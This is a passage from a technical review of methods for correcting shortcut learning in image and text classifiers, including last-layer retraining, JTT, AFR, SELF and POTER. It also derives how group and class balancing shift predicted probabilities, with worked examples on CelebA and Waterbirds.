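| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | One to two minutes per setting, many settings |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | Up to 200 epochs or more per setting, many settings |
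| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | The slowest: trains an image generator and makes four altered images per example |

DFR did badly here largely because of its data. Delzer and Bender gave it no held-out set, to keep the comparison equal, so on most datasets it had 32 training images, eight per group. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already. Delzer and Bender also continued training the old last layer instead of fitting a new one. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so at $p=0.999$ it is 500 times smaller than at $p=0.5$, where a new layer starts. The refit therefore changed very little. On the follicle images, DFR had 93 examples per group, and the network's initial accuracy on them was 81.6%. There DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best of any method, but with about 150 test images,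 its four-point lead may amount to a single image.

Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct simple shortcuts, but their own results count against this, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the brightness of a square defines the label and the background is the shortcut. On one version of it, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% and CFKD reached 88.3% with the same frozen features. Those features therefore contained the core feature, but DFR had too few examples to find it. CFKD did have help from a teacher model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert.

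Choosing between settings was also close to guesswork, because accuracy on a rare group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This particularly hurt RR-ClArC, which has many settings to tune.

### How far "sufficient" holds

The evidence for and against last-layer retraining comes from very different conditions.

| Evidence | Starting network | Refit data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
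| Kirichenko and colleagues, benchmarks | Pretrained | Held out; smallest group 133 on Waterbirds, 182 on CelebA | About level with Group DRO on most benchmarks |
| Le and colleagues, skin images | Pretrained | Held out; 60 per group | Large gain, with signs that the shortcut remains |
| Ye and colleagues, Waterbirds with 10% wrong labels | Pretrained | Held out, with wrong labels too | Worse than with the original pretrained features |
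| Tsoy and Konstantinov | Pretrained, with a near-perfect shortcut | As much clean data as in training | 12–33% of the added error remains |
| Delzer and Bender | Random weights | Reused training images; mostly 8 per group | Small gains on most datasets |

On the standard benchmarks, "sufficient" is a fair description of last-layer retraining if it means matching Group DRO with much less compute, but not if it means removing the shortcut. Yang and colleagues' wider comparison found that balancing the classifier helped with only some kinds of shift, which limits the claim further.

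The small-data results are weak evidence about DFR on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the refit has a pretrained network and over a hundred unseen examples per group. They are more relevant to a medical project with eight rare cases, where the first priority is to collect more of those cases. If a refit has enough examples and still falls short, a stronger pretrained network is the first thing to try.

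## Balancing when group labels are missing

Group balancing and DFR need a label for each example's shortcut value, which requires knowing what the shortcut is. Other methods can derive substitutes from class labels, the geometry of the features or the errors of an ordinary network. Most of these methods still use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings, so "without group labels" often applies only to training.

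### Just Train Twice

A network that has learned a shortcut gets the exceptions to it wrong. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses these errors in place of group labels:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on the whole training set, with each listed example repeated $r$ times.

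If the first network classifies Waterbirds images by background alone, it misclassifies exactly the 184 landbirds over water and the 56 waterbirds on land. With $r=19$, the second training set then has 3,498 landbirds on land and 3,496 over water, and 1,064 waterbirds on land and 1,057 over water. The background no longer predicts the label, although landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

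With real networks, much depends on when the first one stops training. If it stops too early, it misclassifies examples of every kind, and if it stops too late, it has memorised the exceptions and the list is almost empty. Trying another stopping time or value of $r$ also means training another full network. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* that JTT took about three times as long as ERM.

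### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu and colleagues proposed automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method that needs less compute. It uses the network's errors on held-out data, where even a fully trained network still makes mistakes.

1. Train a network by ERM to convergence on 80% of the training set.
2. For each example in the other 20%, record $\hat p_i$, the probability that the network gives to the true class.
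3. Give the example the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$.

4. Starting from the old last layer $\hat\phi$, fit a new one, $\phi$, by minimising $\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi)+\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2$.

The weights stay fixed during the refit. With $\gamma=0$ they only balance the classes, and a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on poorly predicted examples. Here are three examples from the same class with $\gamma=4$:

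| Probability of the true class | $e^{-4\hat p}$ | Weight relative to the first | Share of the three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.022 | 1.0 | 2.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.135 | 6.0 | 16.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.670 | 30.0 | 81.0% |

If the third example is a waterbird and the first a landbird, the class factor raises the ratio from 30 to about 99. Within a class, no example can have more than $e^4\approx 55$ times the weight of another.

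On Waterbirds, $\gamma=4.4$ gave the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although they made up between 1.2% and 73% of the images. This balancing adds noise because the 11 or so held-out waterbirds on land carried 31% of the weight, which limits the effective sample size to about $11/0.31^2\approx 114$.

Qiu and colleagues compared worst-group accuracies, taking most of the figures for other methods from earlier papers. In the chest X-ray data, the task is to detect pneumonia and the shortcut is the source of the image.

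| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 4.4% |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 52.3% |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 56.0% |
| DFR | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 59.8% |

AFR added only 6% to ERM's training time on average. The X-ray gain came with a drop in average accuracy on the training mix, from 95.3% to 70.1%.

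In Qiu and colleagues' untuned runs of AFR, with 100 steps and no penalty, raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 8 increased worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.2% to 84.1% but lowered it on CelebA from 81.1% to 61.0%. They describe AFR as robust to the choice of $\gamma$, and all four accuracies beat ERM's, but a user without group labels would not know whether to raise or lower $\gamma$.

### Why errors cannot balance CelebA

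No value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing CelebA's groups. Blond men had too little weight with $\gamma=0$, and with $\gamma=4$ blond women had so much that accuracy fell for people without blond hair.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better formula would help by training a small neural network to produce the weights. Its inputs were the ERM network's predicted probabilities and the true class, and its loss measured how far each group's total weight was from one quarter. The learned weights never balanced the groups, but they resembled AFR's, falling roughly exponentially with $\hat p$, so AFR's formula seems close to the best available from this information. When the researchers used true group labels to give every group equal weight, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%.

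The experiment covers one kind of weighting network, but a short calculation explains the result. Blond women are 16.5 times as numerous as blond men in CelebA's training set. Let $f_M$ and $f_W$ be the densities of $\hat p$ among blond men and blond women. A weight function $w$ gives the two groups equal totals only if

$$\int w(\hat p)\,\bigl[f_M(\hat p)-16.5\,f_W(\hat p)\bigr]\,d\hat p=0.$$

Weights cannot be negative, so the bracket must be positive somewhere, which requires some level of confidence to be at least 16.5 times as common among blond men as among blond women. If the network misclassifies half of the men and 10% of the women, with similar confidence in both, errors are only five times as common among men. Discarding every correct prediction would then still leave 2,288 women and about 694 men. JTT has the same limitation, because its list also depends only on predictions and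 labels.

### Disagreement between two models

An example can also have a high loss because it is hopelessly ambiguous or has the wrong label. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried a different signal, disagreement between two models. The version of their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), that did best overall has four steps:

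1. Save a copy of the network early in ERM training and another at the end.
2. Run both on unlabelled held-out data, and measure how far their predicted probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Label the classes of the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest divergence.
4. Starting from the final network's last layer, fine-tune that layer on these examples in class-balanced batches.

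Suppose each model computes its "waterbird" score as $\alpha x_c+\beta x_s$, where $x_c$ is the bird's shape and $x_s$ is the background. The early model has $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, and the final model has $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=2$. For a waterbird on water, with $x_c=x_s=1$, both scores are 6. For a waterbird on land, with $x_c=1$ and $x_s=-1$, the scores are −2 and 2, so the models disagree about the class.

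Disagreement is symmetric between the two models, so it does not matter which one relies more on the shortcut. This is useful on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell during ERM training. JTT, by contrast, assumes that the early network relies more on the shortcut.

The next table compares ways of choosing refit data from half of each official validation set. The SELF versions were tuned on the other half, with group labels. Each figure is the mean worst-group accuracy over three seeds.

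| Refit data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out set, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, highest loss | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| SELF, disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Disagreement nearly matches DFR on three datasets. On CelebA, however, selecting examples at random achieved 6.5 of the 10.2 points that disagreement gained over using the whole held-out set, probably because SELF makes smaller changes to the last layer and uses group labels to tune them. The random result also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Disagreement clearly beat random selection only on MultiNLI.

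Refitting the last layer on high-loss examples worked poorly on CivilComments, even though 51% of them came from the worst group, twice the share in balanced data. The refitted layer classified only 0.4% of these examples correctly, so they were too hard, or too often mislabelled, to learn from with frozen features. On CelebA, blond men made up only 2% of the examples selected by disagreement, so group balance alone does not explain SELF's results.

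### The "free lunch" dispute

Class-balanced last-layer retraining (first row of the table above) is the simplest of these substitutes. It works like DFR, but balances the held-out batches by class instead of by group. Compared with retraining on unbalanced batches, this raised worst-group accuracy from 41.9% to 73.7% on CelebA and from 57.6% to 80.4% on CivilComments. It made no difference on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced.

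LaBonte and colleagues also tested how much group balance within a class matters by keeping the classes equal in size and cutting the worst group to 2.5% of its size in group-balanced data. On CivilComments, accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.3%, so class balance accounted for nearly all of the gain there. On CelebA, it fell from 88.7% to 61.1%.

The next experiment tested whether someone with only a training set should use all of it for ERM or hold some back. It compared class-balanced ERM on the whole set with class-balanced ERM on a random 95%, followed by class-balanced last-layer retraining on the other 5%. Neither method used group labels, because there was no tuning.

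| Use of the training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for ERM | 72.6 ± 3.2% | 66.3 ± 3.2% | 60.2 ± 2.7% | 67.4 ± 2.4% |
| 95% for ERM, 5% for the last layer | 72.4 ± 3.5% | 74.1 ± 2.1% | 80.7 ± 1.1% | 64.4 ± 1.1% |

Holding out 5% of the training data and retraining the last layer on it raised worst-group accuracy by 8 points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments, made no difference on Waterbirds, and lowered it by 3 points on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels. The gains were puzzling because the held-out 5% had the same group imbalance as the rest. Retraining the last layer on data the network had already trained on gave almost no gain, which suggested that the improvement came from using unseen data.

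In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, tested a possible explanation. Late in training, a network's features for each class can shrink towards their mean, which is called neural collapse. The common groups dominate that mean, so the last layer would fit them and neglect the rest. The features of held-out data do not collapse, and gradient descent on them would tend towards the maximum-margin boundary, which in some settings treats the groups more equally.

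To test for collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the spread of the $K$ class means, $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_A\,\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\bigr).$$

Here $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, and full collapse would bring the value to zero. An exact calculation for a ResNet-50 would need 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace with random vectors, which took about 2 MiB. On all four benchmarks the value stayed well above zero, even after more than three times the usual training, and was similar on training and held-out data. However, this may understate the collapse in the features that the last layer receives. The measurement used 100,352 features per image, which matches a ResNet-50's output before averaging over positions. The last layer receives only the 2,048 averages, which could collapse more.

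The margin explanation failed too. The retrained layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The correlation between a group's smallest held-out margin and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance. They set the group ratio (minority-group size divided by majority-group size) to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They discarded examples to reach each ratio, while keeping the classes equal and the amount of data in each stage constant. The ERM baseline trained on both sets, and they ran every setting with three seeds.

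Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did worse when the ratio was lower. The two methods' worst-group accuracies had an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because Hill and colleagues list one for each held-out ratio, so each seems to cover just five points as the training ratio changes. The direct comparison of held-out and training ratios better supports their conclusion that the gains come from balance.

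MultiNLI was again an exception, with worst-group accuracy falling as the ratio approached 1. Hill and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's best mix, which still over-represents the common groups. This agrees with the unequal weights Qiao and colleagues learned for MultiNLI.

With the benchmarks' usual group mixes and no class balancing, retraining on a random part of the training data never clearly beat ERM. LaBonte and colleagues' own figures had already suggested this. On CelebA, unbalanced retraining scored 41.9%, while ERM on all the data scored 44.5%. Unbalanced retraining helped only on Waterbirds, where the held-out data came from the better-balanced validation set.

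Hill and colleagues attribute the 2023 gains, where both versions balanced the classes, to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had upsampled the rare class while training the whole network for many epochs, a procedure that collapses on CelebA and CivilComments. Balancing has a much more lasting effect on a linear layer trained on unseen data with frozen features, so retraining recovered what the long training run had lost. In the 2025 experiments, class-balanced retraining matched the best class-balanced ERM model to within one standard deviation, even when it started from a badly balanced model. Three combinations of methods beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, so the choice of held-out examples may matter too.

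The practical advice from 2023 mostly still holds under this explanation. Class-balanced retraining is a low-compute way to repair a network that someone else trained with the wrong balancing or none. It helps little when the network is already well balanced, and on MultiNLI it does harm.

### Whitening the features

Whitening also works without group labels, by removing the bias toward high-variance features that an L2 penalty creates. Long training without a penalty creates the same bias because it moves the model toward the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest parameters.

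Whitening the features makes the maximum-margin solution minimise the average squared margin, up to a constant factor, subject to every margin being at least 1. Suppose one classifier uses the background and has margins of 3 on the 95% of birds that fit the pattern and 1 on the memorised exceptions. Its average squared margin is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6. A classifier that uses the bird's shape and has a margin of 1 everywhere averages 1.0. Whitening favours the shape classifier because the background classifier's larger margins on the easy birds raise its average.

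In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on features from networks fine-tuned on three benchmarks. They fitted class-balanced logistic regressions, with ten seeds for images and five for text. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw features and by 23.6 points over standardised features, so standardising alone lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA but not on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words do not produce a high-variance direction.

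Combining whitening with DFR or AFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. DFR and AFR had usually already moved the classifier away from high-variance directions. The only significant harm from whitening in these comparisons was a loss of 0.8 points on MultiNLI, when it was combined with a method that removes suspect features. Whitening is therefore a low-risk addition to a linear refit if the covariance estimate is stable, though it can still hurt if the core feature is the one with the large variance.

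### When some labels are wrong

Methods that give more weight to errors also give more weight to mislabelled examples. Suppose someone flips 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, and a first network classifies by background alone. About 456 birds on their usual background then have the wrong label, so the network appears to misclassify them. It also misclassifies the 216 birds on the unusual background that still have the right label. JTT's list of errors would therefore be 68% mislabelled images, or 89% if 30% of labels were flipped. AFR has the same weakness, since a landbird that the network recognises with 95% confidence gets $\hat p=0.05$, and so a high weight, if its label says "waterbird".

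Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured the damage and proposed weights that do not depend on the loss. Their method, POTER, compares training examples with a small reference set:

1. From a validation set with group labels, take mainly examples of the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land.
2. Convert these and the training examples into features with a pretrained network.
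3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples' total weight onto the reference examples, where the cost is the squared distance between features. This is the optimal transport problem.
4. For each training example, obtain $f_i$, the rate at which the transport cost would change if that example had slightly more weight.
5. Train the network once with weights proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal they are.

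An example close to the reference set has a low $f_i$ and a large weight. An image of a landbird in a forest, mislabeled "waterbird", is far from images of real waterbirds on land, so its weight is small. On the original Waterbirds data, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 6.3 for landbirds over water, compared with 1.9 and 0.3 for the two common groups.

The table shows worst-group accuracy after training labels are randomly flipped. KNN-RAD, an earlier method, corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, then retrains the last layer.

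| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no flips | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

AFR lost about 30 points on Waterbirds with only 10% of the labels wrong. Group DRO also did badly, even with group labels for the whole training set, because it too gives more weight to data with high loss. The gap between methods was largest when Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the rare groups. With 60% of those labels wrong, KNN-RAD scored 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER scored 78.3%.

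POTER still needs group labels, along with correct class labels, to build its reference set, so it requires much the same information as DFR. Jo and colleagues left DFR on that clean validation set out of their label-noise table, though it would have been the most useful comparison. A user with no group labels would be safer inspecting the highest-loss examples by hand before giving them more weight. If many are mislabelled, class-balanced retraining is a better choice than JTT or AFR.

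### Tuning without group labels

JTT, AFR and SELF all have settings that their inventors chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Without group labels, the nearest equivalent is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model classifies worst. Yang and colleagues tested this and other rules for deciding when to stop training, across many methods. The table shows each rule's change in worst-group test accuracy, in points, relative to the ideal stopping point. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs.

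| Stop at the highest | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −3.2 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −3.5 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| AUROC | −12.2 | −8.2 | −10.4 | −3.2 | −8.4 |
| Average accuracy | −18.6 | −13.7 | −30.9 | −1.9 | −15.0 |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, while choosing by average accuracy lost 15.0. Much of this advantage probably comes from class imbalance. On CelebA and CheXpert, a model can have high average accuracy while missing most of the rare class, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. On MetaShift, where the main problem is a shortcut, the two rules differed by only 0.4 points.

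Worst-class accuracy can fail to reveal a strong shortcut. On data with the Waterbirds training mix, the background-only rule is right for 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds, so its worst-class accuracy is 95% even though its worst-group accuracy is zero. Worst-class accuracy would reveal the problem on the official validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, but not on a random sample of the training data.

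The choice of method also changes when no group labels are available for tuning. In Yang and colleagues' tests without them, JTT scored 48.3% on CelebA, below ERM's 57.6%, and both averaged about 60% over 12 datasets. Much of JTT's published gain therefore seems to come from tuning with group labels. DFR, which becomes class-balanced last-layer retraining when groups are unknown, had the highest average of all the methods, at 66.2%.

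Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, tried to build a better tuning signal. They use an ERM network's predictions to divide each class of the validation data into two parts with different group mixes, then choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst part. On datasets with shortcuts, the minority group's share differed between the two parts by 28.7 points on average. If exceptions made up 10% of one part and 39% of the other, the background-only rule would score 61% on the second, a much clearer warning than 95%. Because the division relies on the network's predictions, mislabelled examples could distort it as they do JTT and AFR.

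If a user can label the groups of only a few examples, those examples are best used for tuning. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR came close to its best worst-group accuracy when tuned on about five group-labelled validation images from Waterbirds. DFR, which fit its last layer to the same images, did worse than ERM. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR once it had more labels.

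## Why balancing changes predicted probabilities

Almost every fix described so far trains the model on a mix of groups that differs from the mix in deployment. If the model fits the training mix well, its probabilities are correct for that mix but wrong in deployment, by an amount determined by the group counts. More training images would not remove this error.

### The shift for each shortcut value

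Let $y=1$ be the positive class, $a$ the shortcut value and $x$ the input. Let $w(y,a)$ be a group's share of the balanced mix and $q(y,a)$ its share of the deployment mix. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the probabilities of the balanced mix has log-odds of

$$\log\frac{P_w(1\mid x,a)}{P_w(0\mid x,a)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid 1,a)}{p(x\mid 0,a)}+\log\frac{w(1,a)}{w(0,a)}.$$

The ratio $p(x\mid 1,a)/p(x\mid 0,a)$ measures how much better the image fits a positive case than a negative one with the same shortcut value. It does not depend on the mix. The correct log-odds for deployment therefore have the same form with $q$ in place of $w$, and subtracting them leaves

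$$\text{shift}(a)=\log\frac{w(1,a)}{w(0,a)}-\log\frac{q(1,a)}{q(0,a)}.$$

With equal group shares, $w(1,a)/w(0,a)=1$ and its logarithm is zero, so the shift is the negative of the deployment log-odds of the positive class at shortcut value $a$. The shift is the same whether the equal shares come from weights, subsampling, upsampling or a balanced refit. Group DRO's shift is harder to predict because its weights change during training and the group counts alone do not determine $w$.

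In the two-feature bird model, ERM added 2.94 to the log-odds over water and subtracted 2.94 on land. The balanced refit removed both terms, which is exactly the shift in the formula.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the formula for a change in the proportions of two classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, covered any number of classes. Their motivating example was a medical study that recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy people, although the disease is much rarer outside the study. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) derived a version for shortcuts, in which the best model for balanced groups equals the ERM model minus the logarithm of each group's share.

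### CelebA, by gender

The table applies the formula to CelebA, with "blond" as the positive class and the training mix as the deployment mix.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 |
| Not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 |
| Blond share | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| Shift in log-odds after group balancing | +3.88 | +1.14 |
| A true 5% becomes | 72% | 14% |
| A true 20% becomes | 92% | 44% |
| True probability at which the model gives 50% | 2.0% | 24.2% |

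For men the shift is $\log(66{,}874/1{,}387)=3.88$. A true probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, so the balanced model gives log-odds of −2.94 + 3.88 ≈ 0.93, or a probability of 72%. The test counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024) give shifts of 3.73 for men and 1.37 for women, because the class proportions differ somewhat in the test set.

The last row shows why average accuracy falls. A balanced model with the usual 50% threshold classifies a man as blond whenever his true probability of being blond exceeds 2.0%. Of 1,000 men with a true probability of 5%, it would classify all as blond and get 950 wrong, whereas a calibrated model would get only the 50 blond men wrong. Because the balanced model classifies those 50 correctly, accuracy on the rarest group rises as average accuracy falls.

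Elkan's analysis also relates these thresholds to the relative penalties for the two kinds of error. If correct predictions carry no penalty, a threshold of 2.0% is optimal when missing a blond man is 48 times as bad as wrongly classifying a man as blond. For women the ratio is 3.1. Anyone who balances the groups and keeps the 50% threshold is applying these ratios, whether or not they would have chosen them.

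Precision falls for a related reason. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied class proportions that change separately in each demographic group. At a fixed threshold, recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$ within a demographic group stay the same, but precision depends on the share $\pi$ of positive cases:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

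Suppose the balanced model has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate for both genders. On balanced data, its precision is 90%. On CelebA's mix, precision falls to 74% among women and 16% among men, where false positives far outnumber the few blond men it finds.

Group balancing also changes how people rank across genders. A man with a true probability of 5% gets the same score as a woman with a true probability of 45%. The order within each gender stays the same because everyone of that gender moves by the same amount. AUROC over the whole dataset can therefore fall while AUROC within each gender doesn't change.

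### Class balancing gives every input the same shift

Class balancing ignores gender and gives the 24,267 blond examples the same total weight as the 138,503 others. This adds $\log(138{,}503/24{,}267)=1.74$ to the predicted log-odds of being blond for every image. A true probability of 5% becomes 23% for men and women alike, and a 50% threshold acts like a 14.9% threshold on the true probability. Because the shift is the same for every image, the ranking and the AUROC do not change. The model also relies on gender as much as before, since the log-odds for a man and a woman with the same evidence still differ by 2.73.

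Saerens and colleagues measured how an uncorrected class shift affects accuracy. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with 500 examples of each of two classes, then tested it on nine different class mixes, with ten repetitions. When one class made up 10% of the test data, accuracy was 90.1% without correction and 94.0% after correcting the predicted probabilities with the true class proportions. When that class made up 90%, the figures were 88.5% and 92.0%. Between 40% and 60%, the correction raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

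### When ERM is the miscalibrated model

The CelebA calculation assumes that gender will predict hair colour as well when the model is used as it did in training. If that link weakens, ERM's probabilities become inaccurate instead. The formula still applies, with the training mix in place of $w$.

The official Waterbirds test set is an example, because its backgrounds carry no information about the bird. The table shows how much the log-odds of "waterbird" shift on that test set for models that have learned the probabilities of their own training mix. It also shows the probability each model would assign to a bird whose true probability is 50%.

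| Training mix | Shift on land | Shift over water | 50% becomes, on land | 50% becomes, over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ERM) | −2.88 | +3.00 | 5% | 95% |
| Class-balanced | −1.68 | +4.20 | 16% | 99% |
| Group-balanced | +1.26 | +1.26 | 78% | 78% |

Group balancing gives the smallest error on both backgrounds. The remaining error comes from an ordinary class shift, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1 in the test set. Class balancing reduces ERM's error on land but increases it over water, where ERM already overestimates the chance of a waterbird.

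At a given shortcut value, a group-balanced model has a smaller log-odds error than ERM once the deployment share of positives has moved more than halfway, in log-odds, from its training level to 50%. In CelebA, that halfway point is a blond share of 12.6% for men and 36% for women. A user who expects about 2% of men to be blond should therefore prefer ERM's probabilities, and one who expects 20% should prefer the balanced model's.

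Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, observed ERM's error in chest X-rays, where the chest drain was again the shortcut for a collapsed lung. They trained a classifier on features from a frozen medical image network, using data in which drains and collapsed lungs usually occurred together. They then tested it on equal numbers of images from each of the four groups. The classifier was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for those without. The test set had only 100 images, so the direction of the error is more informative than its size.

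Such a shift can also mostly reverse a ranking. In the same study, Kina and Petersen tested a fully fine-tuned network on collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one. Its AUROC was 0.23, so it usually gave the healthy lung the higher score for collapse. When the collapsed lungs had drains and the healthy lungs did not, the AUROC was above 0.99.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, trained models to tell low digits from high ones, with colour as the shortcut. They trained at one end of a range of 21 mixes, where colour strongly predicted the class, and tested on every mix up to a complete reversal of that relationship. ERM's AUROC fell steadily as the test mix moved away from the training mix, while models that aimed at balanced groups stayed about level. A model that adjusted its probabilities to each test mix did best at both ends and matched the balanced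 models only in the middle, where colour carried no information. The pattern was similar for X-rays with the patient's sex as the shortcut.

Sun and colleagues' benchmark results are consistent with this explanation. Group subsampling lowered average test accuracy on CelebA from 95.9% to 93.4%, but on Waterbirds, with its balanced backgrounds, accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.2% for ERM. Their adjusted model reached 95.2% on Waterbirds, but it trained on all the data instead of a subsample, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gain.

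If 2% of men and 24% of women are blond, a calibrated model must give a man a lower probability of being blond than a woman whose photograph is equally ambiguous. Sun and colleagues defend this with the example of a medical test, whose result means less when the disease is rare among similar patients. They also acknowledge that relying on a feature like gender is forbidden in some applications, however well it predicts. Users under that restriction have to accept either some miscalibration within groups that share a shortcut value or a less informative model.

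### Weights that shift small populations most

Full group balancing is not the only target. A common scheme in research on fairness, due to Kamiran and Calders, gives each example the weight

$$\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(y,a)},$$

where all the probabilities come from the training data. This makes $a$ and $y$ independent but keeps the overall share of each. Putting the resulting mix into the shift formula gives

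$$\text{shift}(a)=\operatorname{logit}P(y=1)-\operatorname{logit}P(y=1\mid a).$$

These weights move each population's rate towards the overall rate. The larger population contributes more to the overall rate, so its own rate is already close to it and the smaller population's rate has further to move. On CelebA, the weights would raise the log-odds of "blond" by 2.13 for men and lower them by 0.60 for women.

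In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in a simulation with accurate labels. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they drew 10,000 people from two populations, A and B, and fitted classifiers on 70% of them. An outcome such as a disease affected 10% of B and, depending on the scenario, 7%, 10% or 13.5% of A. A made up a fifth or half of the people. When the rates differed, the weights lowered the predicted risk in the population with the higher rate, as the formula requires. The table gives the effect on that population under logistic regression.

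| Size of the population with more cases | Shift in log-odds | Rise in the share of cases missed | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 |
| Majority (80%) | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

For the minority, the share of missed cases rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the populations narrowed, which would count as a success in a fairness report, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The increase in missed cases was larger for a minority than for a majority with all six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

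Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition because the shift was small. A shift of −0.26 raises a 50% threshold to about 57%, so the people whose prediction changed had true probabilities between 50% and 57%. About 154 in every 10,000 minority members lost a positive prediction. Of these predictions, 82 became wrong and 72 became correct, so the changes nearly cancel in the total. CelebA's much larger shift of 3.88 changes predictions even for people who are very unlikely to be blond.

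The finding about small populations depends on the weighting scheme. When every group has equal total weight, the shift depends only on the share of positives at each shortcut value, not on how many people have that value. In CelebA, predicted probabilities shift more for men than for women because blond hair is rarer among men, not because there are fewer men. The simulation also gave its classifiers the population label as an input and made every other input independent of that label. In real data, other features are correlated with the label, so the effects may differ.

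### When the calculation holds

The shift formula gives the exact error only under four conditions.

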